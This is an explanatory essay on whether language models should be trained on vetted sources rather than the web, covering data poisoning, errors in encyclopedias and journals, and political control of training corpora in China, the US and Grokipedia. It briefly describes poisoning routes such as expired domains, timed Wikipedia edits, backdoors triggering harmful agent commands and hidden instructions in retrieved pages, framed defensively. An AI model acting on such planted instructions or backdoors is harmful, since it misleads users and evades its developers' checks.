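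The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), notes that the joint guidance from the NSA and other agencies regards even carefully curated datasets as vulnerable. CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework* points to the guidance's warnings about lapsed domain names and edits timed to snapshots of Wikipedia.

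### Checking the answers instead

Alber and colleagues proposed leaving the training data alone and using vetted knowledge to check what the model writes. Their checker relies on a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as two concepts and the relation between them, such as "insulin, may treat, diabetes". GPT-4 first breaks a model's answer into statements of this form. Software then looks for the closest match to each statement in a graph of 21,706 medical concepts and 416,302 relations. It flags an answer if the graph does not support what the answer states. A separate step counts a negative statement, such as "aspirin does not treat" a disease, as true when the graph contains no such treatment.

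The checker caught 91.9 percent of the harmful passages in a test, and 80.3 percent of the passages it flagged were harmful. Hackaday's *Examining the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Data Poisoning* (2025) puts the size of the test at 1,000 passages. NYU Langone Health, where the team's senior researcher works, says the method runs in nearly real time and works with any model.

The number of false alarms is less encouraging. The supplement also gives the checker's overall accuracy as 78.1 percent, and only one split of 1,000 passages fits all three figures:

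| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages | 657 | 58 | 715 |
| Harmless passages | 161 | 124 | 285 |

The checker therefore flagged more than half of the harmless passages. Its precision looks good because most of the test passages were harmful, which would not be the case in ordinary use. If 7 percent of a model's answers were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, out of 1,000 answers the checker would flag 64 harmful ones and about 525 harmless ones, so only one warning in nine would be right.

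The problem is mostly coverage. The researchers also tried a graph based on a medical vocabulary that the US National Institutes of Health maintains, but that graph had too few relations to connect appendicitis with the removal of an appendix. By the same arithmetic, a checker using it flagged about 92 percent of harmless passages. The better graph had more facts because software extracted them automatically from PubMed without anyone checking each one, so here too the team gained coverage by giving up some vetting.

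Checking answers against a graph of facts still has advantages over a vetted corpus. It can catch a false claim whether the source was a planted comment, a fraudulent paper, an insider or synthetic text from a poisoned model. The graph's owners can correct a wrong entry in minutes, whereas a developer who corrects a training corpus has to train the model again. Capitals, dates and atomic numbers are easy to store in a graph, and people can review one that holds a few hundred thousand such facts. Slanted opinions, misleading omissions and backdoors that make an agent run a harmful command do not fit this format, so the check would miss them.

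The checker could also examine text that isn't part of the training data. Many chatbots now search the web while answering, so even a model trained on a clean corpus can repeat false claims from a page it retrieves, or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden there. For such tools, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* considers hidden instructions in retrieved text often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data.

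## What happens when the trusted sources are wrong?

A model trained on vetted text also learns the mistakes in it, because training does not filter out errors that the sources consistently repeat. Vetted sources rarely get foundational facts wrong, and comparing them with other sources exposes many of their mistakes. The dangerous mistakes are those that all the trusted sources share, because a corpus built from those sources contains nothing to correct them.

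Sources go wrong in four main ways. A slip is an accident, such as a wrong year or a misprinted formula. An outdated claim was reasonable when it was written. For about thirty years, biology textbooks taught that human cells have 48 chromosomes, until two researchers reported 46 in 1956. Fraud means invented data or results. Shared bias arises when the people who write and check the sources have the same blind spots or loyalties. Checking a second encyclopedia will usually expose a slip, because two editors seldom make the same one, but checking a second textbook in 1950 would not have exposed the chromosome error, because it would also have said 48.

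### How often encyclopedias are wrong

In the best-known comparison, now more than twenty years old, the news staff of the journal *Nature* asked independent scholars to review pairs of science articles from Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica. Giles (2005) reported in *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head* that reviewers found 162 errors in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica across 42 topics. That is 3.9 and 2.9 errors per article, according to *Nature study measures Wikipedia against Britannica* (2005) in The Signpost, a newspaper run by Wikipedia's editors.

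The counts included omissions and misleading statements as well as factual errors, and Wikipedia's articles were longer on average. Reviewers found only eight serious errors, four in each encyclopedia. Britannica accused Nature of sloppiness and called for a retraction, but the journal stood by the comparison (Nature, 2006). Wikipedia has changed so much since then that the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

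A more recent Stanford University study, *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025), estimates that at least 3.3 percent of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another, with a margin of 1.7 points either way. Across the whole encyclopedia, that would be between 38 million and 122 million statements. The estimate is based on 700 short factual statements taken at random. A language model searched the rest of the encyclopedia for anything that contradicted them and flagged 44 statements, and people confirmed 23 of those.

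The error rate could be lower or higher than 3.3 percent. When two statements conflict, often only one is wrong, so perhaps half of the 3.3 percent are false. But the search will have missed some contradictions, and errors on points that no other article covers would not show up in it.

Most of the contradictions are slips. In a larger set of 331 that the team confirmed, 55 percent concerned numbers, and in 23 percent the two numbers differed by one, often because of a date. The article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gave his colleague Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but the birth date in Costa's own article made him 34.

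Those 331 contradictions were only about 0.4 percent of the 89,300 statements checked from Wikipedia's "vital articles", the same list that PleIAs used to build SYNTH. The true rate is probably higher, because a quick automatic filter had discarded 98 percent of the statements before anyone looked at them. Still, the low rate may be a sign that the articles a developer would choose first are more consistent than the average one.

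Semnani and colleagues also found that history had the highest rate of contradictions, at 17.7 percent, and mathematics one of the lowest, at 5.6 percent. These percentages include statements that nobody had confirmed and are hard to reconcile with the overall figure, so the ranking is more useful than the numbers.

The 3.3 percent is not comparable to the 6 to 8 percent of web pages that were wrong in Mohri and colleagues' study, because that study checked pages against an answer key instead of against each other. No study has measured Wikipedia and the web in the same way.

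### Mathematics: software that replaces trust

In mathematics, readers can often check a result without trusting its author. In Lean, a proof-checking program, people or AI systems write proofs in a formal language. Lean's kernel, a small central component, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules.

The largest test so far came in November 2026, when the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. He had found it with Anthropic's Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct. They had confirmed four things:

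- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted it as part of Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics.
- The code compiles, as dozens of people found on their own computers.
- The code proves that statement and not a similar one, according to two independent comparison tools.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accept the proof.

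*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 files compiled and that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. One of the independent checkers took less than half an hour.

Writing the formal statement is the step that still depends on human judgement. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) lists ways in which a formal statement can differ from what a mathematician meant. For example, Lean's natural numbers start at 0 and subtraction on them never goes below 0, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The statement "n − 1 is less than n for every natural number n" is therefore false in Lean, because both sides are 0 when n is 0. The original source may also be wrong, or the wording of a problem may have changed, usually through typing errors, as one paper copied it from another.

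Proof checkers can have faults too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Lean's developers responded by encouraging more independent checkers, of which there are now 36, and Breitner wrote one with a formal proof of its correctness. He has not yet seen an AI agent exploit such a bug unless someone asked it to.

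A checked proof may also explain very little. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that Alpöge published only code and a four-page note, not an ordinary paper. DeepSeek found that even research papers did little to improve a model's mathematical reasoning, so millions of lines of proof code are unlikely to teach a model as well as a textbook would.

Writing a proof in Lean is a good way to find gaps that readers have missed. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) describes a submitted proof that no 3-by-3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A referee advised the author to put it into Lean. Large parts went through, but one step would not, and he had to state as a separate assumption something his manuscript had passed over. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol spent eight days putting another paper, *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed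 and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026), into Lean. It found and repaired gaps that several separate AI reviews had missed.

AI systems can also look for mistakes without a formal proof. According to Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, a search for counterexamples in 656 papers from before August 2026 gave these results:

| Result | 656 papers from before August 2026 | 137 papers from August and September 2026 |
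|---|---|---|
| A central claim needs reworking | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| An error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Clear intent, but a literal gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| No counterexample found | 35.7% | 60.6% |

All the papers came from arXiv, which does not referee them. The newer papers may have fewer errors because many mathematicians now check their drafts with an AI model before posting, but the group of newer papers is small.

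Refereed papers contain errors too. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, had AI check a few dozen published papers in his field. It flagged mistakes in five, and all five were real, including one in a theorem of his own from 2023. He adds that mathematicians rarely correct such mistakes in public, although specialists know about them. A model trained on journals would therefore learn the uncorrected version.

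New results written by AI need the same checks. OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 and withdrew three for errors within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

Errors in trusted sources hardly affect foundational mathematics. Students rework the proof of Pythagoras's theorem every year, and Mathlib contains a checked version. A textbook is more likely to mislead a model through a misprint in a worked example or an answer key, and ordinary software can catch many of those by redoing the calculations.

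### History: ten years of Croatian Wikipedia

Historians have nothing like Lean. They rely on editors and reviewers to compare accounts, and on Croatian Wikipedia the editors themselves were the problem.

From at least 2011 until 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition of Wikipedia. They introduced far-right bias and disinformation, reversed other people's corrections, and blocked or banned editors who objected. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts the site, investigated and found "overt historical revisionism". The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* quotes the foundation's view that the group appeared to consist of real-life friends, ideological sympathisers and political allies.

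On Croatian Wikipedia, some of the best defences against malicious edits would have made matters worse. A developer who waits a few months and keeps only the sentences that survive is relying on editors to remove falsehoods. But the administrators there removed the corrections, so the developer would have kept the disinformation. A check for edits by new accounts would have flagged newcomers who disagreed with the administrators.

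Wikipedia's wider community did not step in effectively either. The foundation's report, as reproduced in The Signpost (2021), concluded that the system for raising complaints across language editions had plainly failed and that no adequate alternative existed. The Serbian edition did not fail in the same way, although it is similar in size and age to the Croatian one, shares many linguistic and cultural features with it, and faced similar threats. Researchers who compared the two attribute the different outcomes to differences in how the communities governed themselves.

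A developer could have noticed the problem by comparing Croatian articles on wartime events with the Serbian, German and English ones and having a reviewer look into any disagreements. This comparison works because different people control each edition, and nobody has to decide in advance which edition to believe. The comparison is harder to make for local history that only one edition covers.

### Science and medicine: papers that nobody removes

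Journals retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, a record at the time. That is a few for every thousand papers published in a year. Paper mills produced an estimated 15 to 20 of every thousand papers in the literature, so many fraudulent papers have probably not been retracted.

Honest results that do not hold up are more common. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of psychologists, reported its attempts to repeat 100 published psychology experiments. Of the original studies, 97 percent had found a statistically significant effect, but only 36 percent of the repeats did. Psychology is not typical of all science, and a failed repeat does not prove the original wrong, but the figures do show that peer review is a weak guarantee for a single new finding. Textbooks are safer because they mostly report findings that other researchers have tested many times.

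Models are poor at identifying retracted papers. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted papers. The models classified the paper as not retracted in 82 to 88 percent of cases. When they did identify a retraction, the reasons they gave were often wrong. They made only 28 false claims of retraction for 34,070 sound papers, so the models had a little information about the most notorious cases.

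This is likely because a retraction changes very little text. The journal publishes a short notice, but the paper and every article that cites it continue to present the finding as true. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) includes an example in which a version of Olmo 3 confidently answered a question without accounting for later corrections.

Retracted research is easier to remove from a vetted corpus than from a web crawl. Journal articles have identifiers, so a developer can check them against Retraction Watch's public database and remove retracted papers before training with almost no effort. A web crawl will also contain many news stories and blog posts about the same findings, and these aren't flagged when a paper is retracted.

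That database does not help with treatments that doctors have abandoned, because journals do not retract a paper for being out of date. In the 1980s many doctors gave patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, expecting to save lives. A large trial then found that patients taking two of these drugs died more than twice as often as those taking a placebo. The earlier articles recommending the drugs were honest work, and they remain in the archives without a warning. If a model trains on the whole archive, the old advice may appear more often than the correction. A current textbook would leave out the old advice, which is a reason to prefer textbooks to journal archives for settled medicine.

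### Models trained only on old books

Several teams have trained models only on text from before a chosen date. Most wanted to study how people once thought, or to test whether a model can predict events it has never read about. Their models also show what happens when a developer trains on many of the best sources of a period and those sources repeat the period's mistakes.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.2 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens written between 1700 and 1913. Nearly 98 percent of the text came from Harvard's library books. The model scored 43.3 percent on an easy set of school science questions, where guessing gives about 25 percent. GPT-2 XL, a web-trained model from 2019 with about a fifth as many parameters, scored 50.8 percent. Some of the questions presumably need science that nobody knew in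 1913, so the comparison is harsh, but it suggests that old library books alone are a poor way to teach a model science.

A second project allows a fairer comparison. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model, talkie, that they trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They then trained a "modern twin" of the same design on FineWeb with the same amount of computing. Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language and numeracy but worse on tests of knowledge. Removing the questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

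Levine and colleagues suspect that bad scans and a different mix of subjects explain much of the rest. In a separate experiment, training on old texts transcribed by conventional scanning software was only 30 percent as efficient as training on the same texts transcribed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. Editors in 1900 checked the printed page, so their work does not protect against words garbled later in scanning.

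Controlling what enters a corpus also proved difficult. The talkie team used software to remove anything written after 1930, but an earlier version of the model named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed laws he had signed. The finished model can still give some details of the Second World War. Such facts can enter the corpus through a modern introduction to an old book, or a recent document with the wrong date in its catalogue entry. False statements could enter a large vetted corpus in the same ways.

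What talkie learned about people is more troubling. *The Archive is Not a Toy* (Polay, Farr and Jack, 2026) reports that talkie generated statements that it would not let a Black professor teach its child and that women are intellectually inferior to men. Publishers and reviewers of the time let such views through because many of them shared them.

Polay and colleagues object to treating these answers as representative of what people thought in 1930. The published English record came largely from white, male and elite writers, and talkie's corpus appears to leave out handwritten documents and other languages. Many people in 1930 would have disagreed with the model, but fewer of them were published, and libraries have digitised less of what they wrote. *History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, reports a similar warning from a workshop they organised. The three, whose own Ranke-4B models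 have cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, still see a use for models that reproduce a period's beliefs, provided that readers know what they are looking at.

Much of what the best sources stated in 1930 is still true, including the theorems, the dates of earlier events and the boiling point of water. Their errors were mostly in young sciences and in claims about groups of people. Today's vetted sources probably have errors in similar areas, but nobody can list them yet.

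### When nine sources count as one

Whether a corpus can correct its own errors depends on how many independent sources it has for each fact. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a developer can either use one vetted source that is right 97 percent of the time or go with the majority of several web pages that are each right 80 percent of the time. If the pages are independent, the chance that most of n pages are right is

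P = Σ C(n, k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pages out of n. For five pages, the chances that exactly three, four or five are right are 20.5, 41.0 and 32.8 percent, which add up to 94.2 percent after rounding. The table gives the results for other combinations.

| Sources | Chance of the right answer |
|---|---|
| One vetted source | 97.0% |
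| Five independent pages | 94.2% |
| Seven independent pages | 96.7% |
| Nine independent pages | 98.0% |
| Nine pages, three of them with the same text | 93.0% |
| Nine pages, five of them with the same text | 80.0% |
| Nine pages, all with the same text | 80.0% |
| Three independent vetted sources | 99.7% |

The vetted source is more accurate than a majority vote of five mediocre pages but less accurate than a vote of nine, though only if the nine are independent. If five of the nine copy one page, that page decides every vote and the other four have no effect.

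Removing duplicates can therefore improve accuracy as well as save computing time. If five of nine pages are identical, deleting the four spare copies leaves five independent pages and raises the chance of a right answer from 80 to 94.2 percent. The effect could be large on the real web, which is full of exact copies. But the software compares wording, so if a thousand bloggers each retell the same Wikipedia article in their own words, all thousand posts will survive, though they amount to one source. Such retellings also mean that leaving Wikipedia out of a web corpus does not remove its mistakes.

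A narrow corpus has the opposite problem. SYNTH's hundred or so texts per passage help a model remember a claim, but they all come from a single source, so they add no evidence that it is true. Adding two more reference works of the same quality would cut the error rate from 3 percent to about 0.3 percent, if the sources' mistakes were independent.

The sources' errors may not be independent. *Nature's Wikipedia and Encyclopedia Britannica Analysis*, a short blog post about the 2005 comparison, found that topics with more errors in one encyclopedia also tended to have more in the other, with a correlation of 0.57. Some topics may be harder to write about, or some reviewers may have been stricter than others. The correlation is a reason to doubt the 99.7 percent figure, though it does not show that the two encyclopedias made the same mistakes.

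Real training differs from this vote in important ways. Honest mistakes vary from page to page, so the right answer can win with less than half the pages, and the crowd handles these mistakes better than the table suggests. It does much worse against a widely repeated myth. If only 40 percent of pages are right and the rest agree on the same falsehood, a majority of nine independent pages is right 27 percent of the time, and gathering more pages lowers that figure further. A good vetted source helps most on questions like these, provided that its own editors do not believe the myth.

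## Who decides which sources count as trusted?

The case for vetted sources depends on people agreeing about which ones to trust. They mostly agree on sources for facts like the boiling point of water, but less on sources for history or politically contested science, where whoever chooses the sources gains power over a model's answers. Governments, companies and volunteer editors have all cited accuracy as the reason for such choices, though they usually had other aims too. They differ most in how easily outsiders can see their decisions and get them changed.

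### China's limit on each source

China regulates training text through a national standard for public AI services that took effect in November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation of the standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Before collecting text from a source, such as a web domain, a company must check a random sample of it. If more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not collect from that source. After collection, it must check another sample against the same limit and then filter the text it keeps.

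An appendix lists 29 kinds of content that count towards the limit, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image, pornography, discrimination, defamation and "false and harmful information". Ordinary factual errors do not count. The limit also leaves out a separate part of the appendix, on services such as medical information, which covers content grossly at odds with scientific knowledge.

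Suppose a reviewer samples 100 articles from a foreign newspaper and decides that six of them harm China's image. The company would have to exclude the whole newspaper, including its science reporting. A chemistry website with one in ten boiling points wrong could pass, unless the reviewer considered those errors harmful.

Other parts of the standard do concern accuracy, so its aims are mixed:

| Requirement | Main aim |
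|---|---|
| Bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception" | Accuracy, with majority opinion as part of the test |
| Inspect models regularly for backdoors | Protection against poisoning |
| Exclude incitement against the state and harm to the national image | Political control |
| Exclude "false and harmful information" | Either, depending on who decides what is false |
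| Combine foreign text "reasonably" with domestic text | Unclear, since the standard gives no ratio |

The testing rules give political content more weight than accuracy. Companies need at least 50 test questions for each of the eight risks listed under "socialist core values", or 400 in all, though the eight include violence and pornography. They need only 20 on gross inaccuracy. Another set of questions, on subjects including China's political system and history, tests whether a model refuses questions it should answer, so a company cannot comply simply by making its model avoid those subjects.

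This standard is only recommended, but it carries more weight than that label suggests because it supports the registration process for public AI services. It is based on a technical document from February 2024. CSET doubts that the government can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly. CSET also notes that a draft companion standard for training data includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule in its definition of safety.

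### Official collections and the campaign against poisoning

The Chinese government also helps to supply training text. In June 2026 it finalised a plan to produce more and better datasets for particular industries, including data for robots, according to CSET's *Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026). Such data has little to do with politics, but in late 2023 the Cyber Security Association of China, a body close to the internet regulator, released a free dataset that relied heavily on official documents and state media.

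In *人工智能就绪的公共语料库*, a paper from Fudan University, Zheng and Yang (2026) treat public text collections for AI as a kind of infrastructure. They want developers to be able to find, use and trust the text, but they also list openness, fair access, shared creation and legitimacy as requirements.

In April 2026 China's internet regulator announced a four-month campaign against abuses of AI. MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026) reports that it added data poisoning to the targets of a similar campaign the year before. A commentary in the Communist Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, gave rigged shopping advice and false medical cases as examples, and warned that distorted facts could endanger national security. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) adds that the campaign also covered "harmful values" and "distorted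 cultural narratives", and checked whether companies had registered their models. Doctors can judge whether a medical case is false, but enforcement against "harmful values" depends on which values the regulator considers harmful.

### How Wikipedia's editors judge sources

Wikipedia's volunteer editors decide which sources to trust, and *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025) describes the three rules that guide them. Editors may not add their own unpublished analysis, readers must be able to trace information to a reliable published source, and a guideline explains how to judge which sources are reliable.

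Wikipedia editors keep a public list of ratings for sources that come up often. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, count 880 websites on the list, with ratings from "generally reliable" to "blacklisted". Editors do not enforce the list strictly, and about 2.9 percent of citations in English Wikipedia still lead to sites rated "generally unreliable".

Critics on the American right argue that the ratings favour liberal outlets. Editors have rated Fox News generally unreliable on politics, for example, and its liberal rival MSNBC generally reliable. Some evidence also points to slant in Wikipedia's articles. In a 2018 study of several thousand pairs of articles on American politics, Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu found that Wikipedia's wording leaned further towards the Democrats than Britannica's. David Rozado, in a 2024 report for the conservative Manhattan Institute,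 found that Wikipedia tended to use more negative language about right-leaning public figures than about left-leaning ones.

Neither result settles the dispute. Greenstein and Zhu also found that the gap with Britannica narrowed as editors revised an article more often, which suggests that open editing corrects some of the slant. Negative language about a politician may reflect the politician's actions rather than the editor's opinion. Wikipedia's articles about American politics probably lean modestly, but that is weak evidence about how it treats chemistry or ancient history.

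### Musk's plan to rewrite the corpus

Elon Musk, whose company xAI developed the Grok chatbot, proposed a more drastic remedy in June 2025. He planned to have Grok "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and then retrain it on the result (Business Today, 2025). He also asked users of his social network, X, to submit "divisive facts", by which he meant statements that are politically incorrect but true (The Decoder, *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*).

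Musk's plan resembles SYNTH in that a model writes the training text, but SYNTH's models worked from passages that people had checked. Under Musk's plan, the model would decide which passages were wrong, based only on what it had learned from the uncorrected text and whatever its owner told it.

It is unclear how much of this xAI has done. The company listed web crawling, licensed data and model-written text as its sources in Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* (December 2025). That list is consistent with some rewriting, but xAI was evidently still using the web. Musk's SpaceXAI, which now makes Grok, released Grok 4.5 in July 2026. Musk described it as "maximally truth-seeking", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

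### What independent studies found in Grokipedia

Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, is the closest public equivalent of the rewritten corpus. According to Fortune (2025), Grok was meant to read a source such as a Wikipedia page and decide what was true, partly true, false or missing. Readers can suggest changes but cannot make them.

Triedman and Mantzarlis copied almost all of Grokipedia in its first days. More than half of the articles carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia. Among the rest, 11.7 percent cited at least one website on Wikipedia's blacklist, compared with 0.9 percent of the matching Wikipedia articles.

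Wikipedia's list is not a neutral standard for judging its rival Grokipedia, and Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial service. The two researchers therefore also used reliability scores from outside Wikipedia, which combine several sets of expert ratings. On those scores, 27.4 percent of Wikipedia's citations went to sites in the upper range, compared with 21.3 percent of Grokipedia's. This supports their finding, although people who distrust Wikipedia's editors may also distrust the experts.

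Mehdizadeh and colleagues repeated the comparison with data from September 2026, using 1,000 topics whose Wikipedia articles editors had revised especially often. They sorted almost 600,000 citations by type of source. The table shows the average share of academic sources:

| Subject area | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| History and society | 36% | 14% |
| Science and technology | 35% | 25% |
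| Geography | 29% | 12% |
| Culture | 14% | less than 5% |

Grokipedia relied more than Wikipedia on think tanks, company publications and government documents, and its share of posts and other material from private individuals was almost five times as large. These figures describe the kinds of source used and don't measure accuracy. For example, a census is a better source than a journal article for a town's population.

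The earlier study found 19 academic websites among Grokipedia's hundred most-cited sites and only two among Wikipedia's, which seems to show the opposite. But Wikipedia often cites scholarly books through Google Books or the Internet Archive, and a count of academic websites misses those books, while the later study classified the books themselves.

Evidence about errors is more anecdotal. Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, counted 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word article about him and none in Wikipedia's 700-word one (*Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, 2026). A second Grokipedia article merged him with a baseball player of the same name. He still thinks Grokipedia adds useful details and context that Wikipedia lacks.

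In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, the researcher Renée DiResta criticises Grokipedia's treatment of vaccines and autism for giving prominence to discredited researchers and retracted papers. A model trained on such an entry could learn to treat this settled scientific question as open.

The two encyclopedias used the most similar mix of sources for articles such as those on Switzerland and tropical cyclones, and among the most different for those on the American Revolutionary War, the Holocaust and George Washington. Broad subject area explained only about 2 percent of the variation, so knowing that an article is about history or science does little to predict how much its sources will differ. Still, a developer who wants to teach a model the core of history cannot assume that any respectable-looking encyclopedia is suitable.

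### What the US government asks of the models it buys

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Under the text published in the Federal Register, agencies may buy only language models that prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and indicate uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The models must also be politically neutral. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, said the order was mainly aimed at diversity, equity and inclusion, so here too a demand for accuracy came with a political purpose.

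*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget director, turned the order into purchasing rules. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) found the memo less political than the order and closer to the government's usual approach to high-risk contracts. The memo exempts national security systems. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their internal rules, and GovExec (2025) reports that they must also review existing contracts and change those that do not comply. Vendors can offer training summaries and test scores as evidence of compliance, and agencies should not ask for a model's weights, according to CDO Magazine.

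Unlike the Chinese standard, the order applies to a model's answers and leaves companies free to choose their training text. But it names no reference for deciding what is historically accurate, so agencies and vendors have to choose one themselves. Enforcement is also difficult because, as Lawfare notes, a language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next.

### Four remedies

**Published source lists.** Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued, arguing that the law exposes trade secrets and compels speech (Sokhansanj, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, 2026). In March, a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). xAI appealed, and in July a ruling was expected later in the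 year (CAIDP, *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*).

The law requires only a "high-level summary" that covers twelve topics, and a developer might be able to meet this requirement without naming individual websites. A reader could then learn that a model was trained on news articles but not which publishers they came from. A full list of websites would reveal more, but it would also help attackers choose targets.

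If several groups each build a corpus, no single owner controls what every model learns, and developers can compare the corpora. Both benefits depend on the corpora being independent. At launch, Grokipedia's article on an Indian power station opened with the same grammatical error as Wikipedia's, "Commissioned on 1996", so agreement between the two on such a page doesn't show that either is right. The people who correct the two encyclopedias are more independent. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) found only a weak similarity between the groups of contributors working on the same pages, though it covers just a short period after Grokipedia began accepting suggestions.

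China's standard also requires several sources for each language, but all of them must pass the same political test. Even with independent collections, each political camp could train a model on the corpus it prefers, and users would then get their own side's account from a model that sounds impartial.

Outside researchers could examine Grokipedia without xAI's help because its articles are public. Most training collections are not, so an outside audit would need the developer's consent or a law. The audit's criteria also matter. Under the Chinese standard, assessors read at least 4,000 items of each type of data and pass the collection if 96 percent are free of the listed risks. Passing could show that a company obeyed the rules without showing that its text is true. Even labelling sources by type can be hard. Mehdizadeh's two human coders agreed with each other on only 30 percent of the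 citations that two AI models had labelled differently.

**A right to appeal.** Wikipedia's arguments and past edits are public, and readers can challenge them on the site. Grokipedia was faster at first, typically deciding on a suggested edit in about three minutes, but its system depended entirely on the company. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found no decisions after late April and 13,002 suggestions still waiting on the pages they sampled. One of these was that SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, had gone public. Some corrections that Grok had earlier accepted now appeared in the log as rejected. Adair reports that updates resumed in late September.

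China's standard requires companies to accept complaints from the public and set time limits for handling them, but gives an excluded publisher no way to contest its exclusion. Open systems can also fail, as Croatian Wikipedia did when administrators handled complaints about their own actions. An appeal therefore needs a judge who did not make the original decision.

Of the four, publication has to come first, because nobody can audit or appeal a choice they cannot see. But publication alone changes nothing. While Grokipedia was frozen, for example, readers could see an entry they disliked but could not get it changed.

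### The choices inside a web crawl

Supporters of vetted sources can reply that training on the web also requires people to make choices about sources. Someone still writes the blocklist, picks the examples of good text that a filter learns from, and decides how much of each topic to keep. These decisions have social effects, such as favouring writing by students at wealthier schools, and most companies never publish the decisions.

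A developer who trains on an open crawl without choosing sources also leaves part of the choice to whoever publishes the most. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit of Common Crawl, found material from Pravda and Glassbridge, two networks of websites that spread pro-Russian and pro-Chinese propaganda.

The reply is a good answer to anyone who calls the web neutral, but it does not make the two approaches equally risky. Quality filters mostly judge style and topic, so several accounts of a disputed event will usually pass them. A list of approved sources can exclude one account completely, and its owner may intend that. A published list does have the advantage of being easier to challenge, because a critic can read the names of a few hundred reference works and object to some of them, whereas even the engineers who built a filter may struggle to explain why it rejected a particular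 page.

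## Can a model read the whole web and still learn which sources to believe?

Developers can favour vetted text without giving up the web. They can label every text with its source, add vetted text near the end of training, or give the model a vetted collection to consult as it answers. Labels affect what a model learns, and in one experiment a model learned new statements more readily from a source that had proved reliable. But the effect was small, and an attacker could also build a reputation for reliability. Keeping facts outside the main network has raised scores more than labelling has, at least in small models. Errors are also much easier to correct when those facts are in documents.

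### How much a model can store

The case for source tags rests partly on an experiment about how many facts a model can hold. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured facts in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, so a fact with 200 possible answers takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. The researchers invented people with random birth dates, birth cities, universities, subjects, employers and pronouns, then trained models from scratch on their biographies. Leaving out the name, each biography contains

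log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) ≈ 47.6 bits

The first number is the count of possible birth dates, and the others are the counts for the remaining details in the same order.

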